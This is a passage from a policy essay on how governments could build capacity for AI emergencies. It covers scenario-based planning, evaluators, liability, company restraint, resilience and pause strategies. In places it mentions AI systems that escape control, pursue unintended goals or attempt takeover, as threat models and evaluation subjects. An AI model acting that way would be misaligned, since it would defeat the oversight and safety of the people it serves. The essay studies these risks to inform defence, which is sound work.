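Historians could test this more fairly by listing crises before looking at how governments responded, since people tend to remember the famous cases of unity. For each crisis, they could count the days until agencies stopped giving contradictory instructions. In the Anthropic dispute, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon were still contradicting each other in public after six months. If agencies stop doing so within two or three weeks in the next serious AI incident, and still agree after the first expensive decision, scenario writers will have better reason to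 treat Washington as a single actor. In China, researchers could check whether companies and provinces hand over chips and model weights when Beijing tells them to, and whether their reports match what outsiders can count.

War-game designers could test this by giving the same crisis to 40 groups. In half of the groups, one team would play each government. In the other half, each government would be split into agencies that sit in separate rooms, have budgets to protect and see only part of the intelligence. If the divided governments reached similar decisions in similar time, plans that treat a government as a single actor could stand. If they often sent the other side contradictory signals, Hendrycks and colleagues would need to explain how a rival could tell a threat from confusion.

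## Building government capacity before it is needed

In September 2026, six months into the dispute over Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department were still contradicting each other. A president could decide in an afternoon which agency leads in an AI emergency, but staffing an inspectorate takes years. How much capacity a government can build in time therefore depends on which abilities it will need, and nobody knows what the first serious AI emergency will look like.

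Mengesha and colleagues designed their planning method for that situation. Planners look for abilities that would help in many different crises instead of predicting the most likely one. American defence planners and Dutch flood engineers already work similarly.

### From scenarios to priorities

Planners start by choosing scenarios that differ as much as possible. The pilot study covered four kinds of threat: loss of control over an AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each kind, the researchers chose three either-or questions in advance. For cyber threats, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers looked for a severe scenario to fit each combination.

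They settled the questions first to avoid a mistake that American emergency planners made in the 2000s. Twelve of the planners' 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, so their list of capabilities also leaned towards terrorism, and it stayed that way long after the threats had changed.

The next step is to pair actions with targets. For example, pairing "contain" with "deployment" means cutting off a model that people are already using.

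For each pair in each scenario, raters then decide whether the scenario calls for it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score its effectiveness and harmful side effects from one to three. Shutting down every data centre in a country might stop an escaped model, but it would also cut hospitals off from their records, so it would score high on both.

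Last, the government chooses a decision rule and counts how many scenarios satisfy it for each pair. Different governments can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might want anything that helps without doing severe harm. Another might count only functions that change the outcome, or only those it would need in the worst cases.

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 functions, so it is too small to guide what a government buys. The researchers also did the rating themselves. In a complete exercise with 28 scenarios, a single rater would have to make 9,100 judgements, five for each of the 1,820 combinations of function and scenario.

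Still, some of the results are plausible. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. They ranked low only when the researchers counted just the functions that decide the outcome. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for cutting off a deployed model. Coordination helps in almost every scenario, but it doesn't shut down a deployed model by itself.

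The raters thought that governments could improvise very little. They estimated that what a government could improvise would fall short of what the scenarios called for by 62 percent for loss of control and 57 percent for concentration of power. The shortfall was under 40 percent for biological and cyber threats, because health agencies and cybersecurity centres already do some of the work.

### When every part has to work

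A government is much more likely to handle a crisis that needs only three functions than one of the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, which need 12 functions that have no substitute. If the functions succeed or fail independently, the relative gap between the two chances of success narrows as each function becomes more reliable.

| Chance that each function works | Chance that all 3 work | Chance that all 12 work |
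|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 28% |
| 95% | 86% | 54% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% |

A government that perfected one of the 12 and left the others at 90 percent would raise its overall chance of success only from 28 to 31 percent. Funding one excellent institute may therefore add very little protection against this kind of crisis.

Real failures often share a cause, which raises the chance that all 12 functions work. Suppose that each function still fails 10 percent of the time, but half of those failures happen because the whole government is paralysed, perhaps by a dispute over who is in charge. The chance that all 12 work then rises to about 50 percent, because more of the failures happen at the same time. If every failure had that one cause, the chance would be 90 percent.

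Backups are also less useful when they can fail for the same reason. With two independent ways to cut off a model, each 90 percent reliable, a government would succeed 99 percent of the time. If half of each method's failures came from the same paralysis, it would succeed about 95 percent of the time, and a third method with the same weakness would barely help.

The number 12 could be too low, because nobody has rated the other 52 functions, or too high, because raters may overlook substitutes that people would find in a real emergency. In 2017, for example, an independent researcher stopped the spread of WannaCry by buying a domain name, a step that no government's plan had included.

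### Britain's risk register and its AI futures

British officials mostly prepare by ranking risks according to likelihood and impact. The assessment behind their national risk register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk they give less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. It also treats AI as a chronic problem, like an ageing population, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. This makes it easy to leave out an unfamiliar AI disaster. The long focus on influenza before Covid showed that a ranking can badly mislead officials even when its top risk is real.

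The Government Office for Science took nearly the opposite approach in its AI scenarios for 2030. It combined six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, into five futures, and didn't estimate how likely each future was. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and most harms stay contained. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks, and some systems pursue goals that nobody intended.

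A department that finds its policy would fail in Take-Off still has to work out which powers and staff it lacks, and capability-based planning is a way to do that. Mengesha and colleagues checked their scenarios against the five futures and found that each scenario could happen in at least two of them, though few fitted Slow Burn. An official therefore can't dismiss the scenarios as outside the government's thinking. But the futures have no probabilities, so fitting two of them doesn't show that a crisis is likely.

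The risk register also has merit, because it at least makes officials state and defend their guesses about likelihood. No government can prepare for everything, and planners who refuse to estimate likelihoods end up weighting risks by how many scenarios of each kind they happen to include. If they added ten more cyber scenarios to the collection, functions useful against cyberattacks would move up the list.

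Britain's National Capabilities Assessment, which the Cabinet Office led in 2026, could combine the two approaches. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, no department is responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis.

### Leads, networks and information

The cheapest way to build capacity is to decide who does what. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the think tank CNAS, proposed that CAISI lead on AI risks across the federal government, and that the White House science office and the National Security Council run a working group to strengthen coordination between agencies. The White House has had an AI task force since October 2026 that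 could do this work, but the next president could disband it.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), uses history to argue for building networks early. It compares the 2008 financial crisis, WannaCry and Covid, and concludes that crises mostly empower institutions that already exist. Central banks could act immediately in 2008. During WannaCry in 2017, some British hospital trusts shut down their own computers because central advice came too late. The World Health Organization already existed when Covid began, but it had no way to enforce its advice.

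Three cases are limited evidence, and one of them suggests that a new body can be ready quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had opened only seven months before WannaCry, but it coordinated much of the national response. It had inherited experienced staff from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A government can probably reorganise existing experts within months, but training new ones takes longer.

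Diplomats can also prepare, and Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before countries are willing to sign them. The United States did this with a plan to phase down HFCs, a family of gases used in refrigerators, and had the text ready years before governments agreed on the phase-down in 2016. A draft agreement on AI incidents could save weeks of negotiation, but governments would still need inspectors to enforce it.

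Getting information from companies takes more legal work. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate competently later. It distinguishes between rules that make companies publish information and rules that make them report it privately to the government, which can cover more sensitive details. California's publication law took effect in January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice includes reporting to a regulator.

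The Biden administration proposed requiring companies building the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the US Commerce Department. According to Winter and Bullock, this would have meant about five companies sending one email every few months. No company objected to the basic idea, but officials dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The new task force has since told companies to report incidents under a nonbinding accord. Egan and colleagues had recommended planning for compulsory reporting and testing in case companies stopped cooperating.

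Winter and Bullock also want flexible definitions. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for its best system. A regulator could have changed the threshold much faster than the legislature could have passed another bill. But a regulator that can redefine whom it regulates has considerable power, which is one reason legislators write such numbers into law.

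### How much money can buy

Hiring is the hardest part of these plans. Private companies may pay AI experts many times a government salary, and federal hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts the government could call in during an emergency. This would be cheaper than employing them permanently, but many of the best candidates would work for the companies under investigation.

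Chatham House contrasts the £100 million over two years that Britain first promised its AI institute with an estimated $527 billion in capital spending by the largest computing companies in 2026. The comparison understates what governments can do, because a regulator has to test models, not build them. About two years after Britain announced its institute, it employed more than 100 technical staff. A rich country can evidently set up a small expert body in that time if its leaders want one. Building an agency with thousands of vetted inspectors, which a treaty might need, would be a much larger task.

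Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the cost, given what AI might do. That is a reasonable answer to a finance ministry that objects to doubling a small institute's budget, but a poor guide to choosing between projects, since almost anything might have a 5 percent chance of helping and experts who work on one project can't work on another. A government that spends heavily may also just hire evaluators away from independent groups that were already testing the same models.

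### AI as extra staff

AI itself might relieve the shortage. The Government Office for Science cites estimates that by February 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours about half the time, up from four-minute tasks two years earlier. Justin Bullock and colleagues imagine a team of AI agents doing a policy analyst's work. One agent would read regulations, another would check case law and a third would contact outside experts, and then a human would approve the result. An understaffed regulator could use such a team to read every safety report companies send it.

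They also expect better AI to make some government decisions fairer. An automated American tax system selects returns that claim a credit for low-paid workers, partly because those returns are simple enough for it to handle. The resulting audits fall heavily on Black single mothers. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich instead.

But faster analysis speeds up only part of the work. If an inspectorate takes 18 months to set up and six of those go on analysis and drafting, AI that did that part ten times faster would still leave a year of budgeting, vetting and lawsuits. The tax department that ignored its own fraud detector had good analysis but no process for acting on it.

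In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi object to the idea that a bureaucracy mainly carries out orders from the top, and that better machines could therefore do it more faithfully. Officials constantly choose between aims that can't be measured on a common scale. In the Second World War, the American board in charge of production had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no formula could determine how many trucks were worth how many refrigerators.

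Their other objection is that every summary leaves something out. An AI system that condenses 100,000 public comments will probably capture the common complaints but may miss one from an engineer who has noticed a new fault. Officials can also learn to write reports that make them look good to the AI, as Chinese provincial officials already do with growth statistics.

The point about summaries may weaken as models improve, and human officials miss things too, but the point about incompatible aims doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. People have no formula for choosing between such aims either, so this isn't an argument for keeping AI out. But a minister or judge can be made to answer for the decision. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI would be very useful for translating between the jargons of different armed services, or for joining up records scattered across field offices. Both uses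 would make a government more coherent and leave the difficult choices with people.

Replacing officials before AI can do their work is riskier. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, Farrell recalls telling someone close to DOGE, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led in 2025, that tearing out the government's ability to make decisions would harm the country. The person replied, as Farrell paraphrased it, that this didn't matter because AGI would arrive by late 2026. One conversation can't explain DOGE's cuts. But even if the forecast had been right, agencies would have spent the months before AGI without people who knew which records mattered and whom to call. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* warns against the opposite mistake of rejecting AI because DOGE used it badly.

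Heavy reliance on AI would also create a new way for several government functions to fail at once. If one company's model monitors for incidents, drafts orders and coordinates agencies, a single flaw could disable all three functions. In an emergency where humans had lost control of an AI, officials might have to stop trusting that model when they most needed it. Agencies also need to know how to work without such tools for a week, since parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US government decision.

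### The narrow corridor

A government that could trace every chip, read every company's test results and shut down any model within an hour would be well prepared for an AI disaster. It could also use those powers against a newspaper or an opposition party.

Bullock and colleagues describe the danger using Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor". The corridor lies between a despotic state, which is strong enough to suppress its citizens, and an absent state, which is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights. It is narrow because governments and the groups outside them both keep trying to gain power, and a country stays in it only while each can check the other.

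AI could leave a state with too much power or too little. Cheap monitoring would let a government punish every minor offence, including those that police now sensibly ignore. For example, human drivers often roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and Tesla's driving software learned to do the same. American regulators made Tesla recall the software in 2022, but applying that standard to every human driver would seem draconian. AI could also weaken the state by helping criminals create false identities and financial arrangements too complicated for officials to follow.

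Keeping the state weak is therefore also risky. Winter and Bullock argue that an unprepared government is more likely to respond to a crisis with drastic measures, such as Aschenbrenner's Project. They are probably right that a government that understands the problem can use milder ones, as South Korea and Taiwan did by testing early for Covid.

More worryingly, AI could remove a check on rulers that nobody designed. Until now, a ruler who wanted to carry out a policy in every town has needed thousands of officials, who could delay, leak or refuse. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, who went on to draft much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicting that managers will say "jump" and millions of AI agents will ask "how high?" A president with such a workforce would gain what Mann calls despotic and infrastructural power at the same time.

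Farrell and Shalizi themselves doubt it would go so smoothly. Officials would learn to manipulate the systems, and a state that represses dissent destroys the evidence it needs to predict the next protest. Their "hesitant bet" is that AI will make bureaucracies less controllable than either enthusiasts or critics expect. That is somewhat reassuring, but clumsy surveillance can ruin the lives of the people it picks out.

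Some kinds of capacity carry less of this risk. A government that gets better at testing models for dangerous abilities gains little that it could use against its citizens. Privacy technology could also make inspection less risky, for instance by letting an inspector confirm that a training run stayed below a legal limit without seeing the company's data or its customers' messages. Winter and Bullock also propose that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This would restore part of the check that human officials provide, though someone would have to decide what the system should do when the law is unclear. For example, two federal courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

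Emergency powers are the hardest case. Winter and Bullock leave them out of their recommendations, partly because of the Anthropic dispute. Yet in the pilot, cutting off a deployed model was the function that most often decided the outcome, and a government needs more than expertise to do that. Leaving such a power unwritten doesn't prevent its use either, since Hegseth turned to a law from 1950. Chatham House proposes writing the powers into law in advance, with defined triggers, limits set by judges and strict transparency.

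A narrow power of that kind seems safer than a broad one stretched to fit. Congress could, for example, allow an agency to suspend a model for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a judge decided the danger was real and renewed it. Without technical advisers who worked for the court, the judge would have to rely on the government's account of the danger. A country that hires AI experts for its agencies should therefore hire some for its courts and legislature too.

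## Strategies that demand less of governments

The first serious AI emergency may come before a country has trained its inspectors or hired experts to advise its judges. Some strategies require less of the state than a treaty or a national AI project does, but all of them still require some government action.

| Strategy | What the state still has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules with triggers set in advance | Monitor a few things and act when a trigger is met | Officials find a reason to wait |
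| Outside evaluators, insurance and liability | Run courts and check the evaluators | Evaluators depend on the companies they assess |
| Restraint among companies | Make holding back worthwhile | One competitor carries on |
| Resilience | Keep utilities, hospitals and software working | Damage spreads from the least prepared |

### Rules that leave little to judge

A regulator needs far fewer experts to check dates than to decide whether a new model is dangerous. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the company could use that version only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

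Even this rule requires some judgement. It would cover only models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so somebody would have to measure capability. Auditors would also need to see which models employees were running, because otherwise a company could use a model without filing its hash. An auditor could authorise early use in an emergency, which would give companies a reason to call many things emergencies.

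Fixing a response in advance is meant to stop leaders from hesitating. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan would name a trigger, a response and the resources set aside for it. Filers might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pay to avert a shared catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger began, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. A clear trigger might therefore help even if it is set at slightly the wrong level.

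But a clear trigger doesn't guarantee action. European Union countries had agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3 percent of national income or face penalties. When France and Germany broke the limit, finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the process that could have led to fines. A government would be under similar pressure not to enforce the rules if its most valuable AI company exceeded an agreed limit.

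Triggers can also come too late. Since 1991, American regulators have normally had to close a bank within 90 days of its capital falling to 2 percent of its assets. After 2008, many banks reported low capital only when their loans had gone bad, and the deposit insurance fund still lost heavily. Capability tests could lag behind the danger in the same way. Mengesha adds that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility, and that monitoring decays into occasional check-ins without steady funding.

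### Evaluators, insurers and courts

A government short of experts could leave the technical work to outsiders such as METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities. One of its evaluators described on the blog Planned Obsolescence how METR prepared a report on the risk of companies losing control of their AI. METR had to justify each question in advance. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they wanted. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

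The evaluator still thinks outside auditing is the most likely substitute for Plan A's full publication of research, and wants more assessments by evaluators working inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a law that gives such evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Better access would help them find problems, but a company could choose a more lenient evaluator next time, so a regulator would still have to judge the evaluators.

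The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator can't do that. The FAA lets some of Boeing's own employees approve parts of its designs on the agency's behalf, since they know the aircraft best. The MAX's flight-control software could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash, in October 2018. A second plane crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people and led to a 20-month worldwide grounding, according to NBC Bay Area.

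A government watchdog found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process (Insurance Journal, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, 2021). It also found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of the Boeing employees who approved designs, and still had too few engineers. A shortage of engineers is a good reason to delegate, but it also makes the delegated work harder to supervise.

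A small AI regulator could partly get around this by repeating some tests itself. Suppose evaluators approve 40 models a year and the regulator retests four of them at random. The regulator would have about a 70 percent chance of catching at least one wrongly approved model if there were ten, but only a 10 percent chance if there were one. Spot checks can therefore expose careless evaluators, but they are poor protection if a single dangerous model could cause a disaster.

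Liability needs fewer technical officials, because courts decide after harm has happened. Amodei argues that regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability and that obeying an AI law should not protect them from lawsuits. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and both think that liability alone is not enough. Boeing's liability for crashes, for example, did not prevent two of them. One reason liability falls short is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion took a 1 percent risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 trillion, but the company would expect to pay at most $10 billion.

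Insurers could in principle refuse to cover a company that took too few precautions, but they have to be able to price the risk. After the September 11 attacks, many people feared that insurers would stop covering terrorism because its possible scale was so uncertain. Congress responded in 2002 by agreeing to share the largest losses. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) sees similar uncertainty about AI. If Congress did the same for AI, insurers would have less reason to charge reckless companies more for the worst cases.

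### Restraint among companies

The safety accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 relies mostly on the companies to supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei thinks companies can improve each other's behaviour through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is a believable incentive to publish safety research or admit evaluators, but probably a much weaker one to slow down, since a company that does so could lose its lead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed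 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

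The AI Futures Project modeled the delay's effect on AI progress as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with existing models during the delay, then use those methods when training resumes.

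Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much such waits would delay superintelligence, while Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
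|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | No separate estimate | No separate estimate | 126 days later |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | No estimate |

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their similarity is weak evidence that either is right. Both also assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

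By this measure the training delay achieved almost nothing, but its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work on protecting model weights could be far more valuable than two or three days of slower progress. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work. Critics who want a halt are unimpressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

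A government could strengthen these incentives by favouring careful companies when it awards contracts. It might also have to assure competitors that an agreement to slow down would not break antitrust law. If one company still refused, the others would lose ground to it unless the government made the rule compulsory. Amodei himself wants legislation partly for this reason, and that legislation would again require a regulator.

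### Preparing for accidents

Jackson's RAND paper starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. AI agents will act quickly inside systems that are already like this, so Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal. Companies could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. Power companies could keep manual controls, and data centre operators could learn to switch off one customer's misbehaving AI without disconnecting other customers.

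Most of this work would fall to organisations that already exist, which is a big advantage if the state is slow to build new ones. But they have to do it well. To be able to work without AI, a hospital has to keep training its staff to do tasks that a machine normally does. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A software maintainer with no spare staff couldn't respond well to a series of such failures.

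Jackson also warns that a company may not bother with precautions if a careless supplier could disable it anyway. Governments could set minimum standards, but would then need people to enforce them.

Countries have a competitive reason to invest in resilience. Jackson imagines a country that gets advanced AI later than its rival but has 5 percent lower costs from AI accidents. Suppose the leader gets benefits worth 100 a year from AI and has accident costs of 98, for a net gain of 2. The slower country's costs would be about 93, for a net gain of 7. If it started five years late, its total net gains would catch up with the leader's about two years after it started. These invented numbers make accidents nearly as costly as AI is beneficial. If accident costs were smaller, the head start would matter for much longer.

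Frelinger and Mueller apply similar thinking to national security. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster whichever course the technology took. It would not try to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down. The military part would still demand a lot of the Pentagon, which would have to adapt its defences as quickly as rivals improved their weapons.

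Resilience also has a limit. Paper records can keep a hospital open when an AI model fails, but they wouldn't help against a superintelligence that was trying to kill everyone. Jackson deliberately focuses on incidents less severe than that.

### Plans A to D

The AI Futures Project already matches strategy to political will. In Marsh's summary, Plan A is the international slowdown. Under Plan B, the US government is committed but has no strong agreement with China. It tries to build a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging Chinese projects, and then uses that lead for alignment research. Under Plan C, one or more companies that care somewhat about alignment lead the race, with little government involvement. Under Plan D, companies race and the leader isn't worried about alignment, though a handful of its employees work on it.

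In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) roughly estimates how much time safety researchers would get under similar plans: about ten years under Plan A, one to three years under Plan B, and two to nine months under Plan C. Under Plan D, a small team inside the company would have to work with limited compute. Marsh thinks that Plan A is by far the safest but also the least likely, and that Plans C and D are the most likely.

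These plans rank governments by what those governments want to do. A similar ranking for capacity would use what governments have shown they can do, with the hardest tasks at the top.

| What the government has shown it can do | Strategy it could support |
|---|---|
| Inspect a rival's sites, admit the rival's inspectors and respond to violations within days | A treaty such as Plan A |
| Recognise a dangerous model, block it and defend the decision in court | Licensing of frontier models |
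| Count chips and monitor large training runs at home | Compute limits, waiting periods or a temporary halt |
| Make companies report incidents and pay for harm | Outside evaluators, insurance and liability |
| Keep power, hospitals and payments working through a long disruption | Resilience, with whatever restraint companies choose |

A single ladder is a simplification, because a government might count chips well and still be unable to keep hospitals open. It is useful mainly because it separates political will from capacity, which Plans A to D combine. Plan B takes less political will than Plan A, since nobody has to reach an agreement with China, but it may take just as much capacity. The government would have to protect its model weights, slow down China's projects without starting a war, and know when to stop and work on alignment. A government with the will but not the capacity could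 end up with a more dangerous race and no lead to use for alignment work.

Plans A to D also don't clearly cover a government that is very willing to act but not very capable. Such a government might do best with a blunt temporary halt, which needs a lot of political will but fewer expert judgements than Plan A or Plan B.

### When the modest plan is the better bet

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much capacity a demanding plan needs. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if governments do nothing. A demanding plan cuts that by 60 percentage points if the state is capable but by only 5 if it isn't. A modest plan cuts it by 25 points either way. If *p* is the chance that the state is capable, the demanding plan is better when

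60*p* + 5(1 − *p*) > 25

which means that *p* has to be more than about 36 percent. A government with only a 28 percent chance of managing all 12 essential tasks in a loss-of-control crisis would fall short of this.

Small changes to the assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Chance of a capable state needed to prefer the demanding plan |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 36% |
| The demanding plan cuts risk by 15 points even if the state is incapable | 22% |
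| The demanding plan adds 10 points of risk if the state is incapable | 50% |
| The modest plan cuts risk by only 10 points if the state is incapable | 13% |

The lower threshold of 22 percent has some support, because a chip register that misses a tenth of the chips could still be useful. But building huge data centres under a treaty and then failing to control them could do harm, which supports the 50 percent threshold. Even modest plans depend on how capable the government is, as the last row shows. If evaluators do no better than the FAA did at supervising Boeing, the modest plan loses much of its advantage.

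A government could also test its capacity before choosing a plan. Accurate tests that left enough time to change course would let it use the demanding plan if it was capable and the modest one otherwise. If it had a 36 percent chance of being capable, testing first would cut the risk by about 38 points on average, compared with 25 for either plan alone. Even an expensive test, such as spending a year hiding chips from inspectors to see whether they find them, could be well worth it.

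### If modest measures are too slow

All of this assumes that modest measures do some good, but they may also fail if AI progress is fast enough. Suppose a modest plan cuts the risk by only 3 points because evaluators and insurers can't keep up. The demanding plan is then better no matter how unlikely a capable state is, since it cuts the risk by 5 points even when the state fails. But with only a 10 percent chance of a capable state, the demanding plan still leaves the risk at about 60 percent. Neither plan is good enough, so the low capacity of governments becomes a reason to slow AI down.

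Some researchers think the world is already close to this situation. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence around early 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks that if the leading company doesn't solve alignment during the intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe will often require drastic slowing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within the same period and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

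Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States tries hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race anyway, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

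A weak government is more likely to manage a short pause than to carry out a treaty, because it can order a few companies to stop large training runs even with few inspectors. Checking that they had stopped all AI research would be harder. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a longer pause would probably need China's cooperation. If AI progress turned out to be slow, the pause would have delayed useful medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety.

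Jurkovic suggests lobbying California and persuading companies to pause without waiting for government. He would turn to the federal government if a much worse AI incident occurred. Persuading companies avoids relying on weak governments, but competition makes it hard for companies to hold back. A pause would gain more than a few days only if companies stopped the research that Anthropic continued during its training delay, and their main competitors stopped too.
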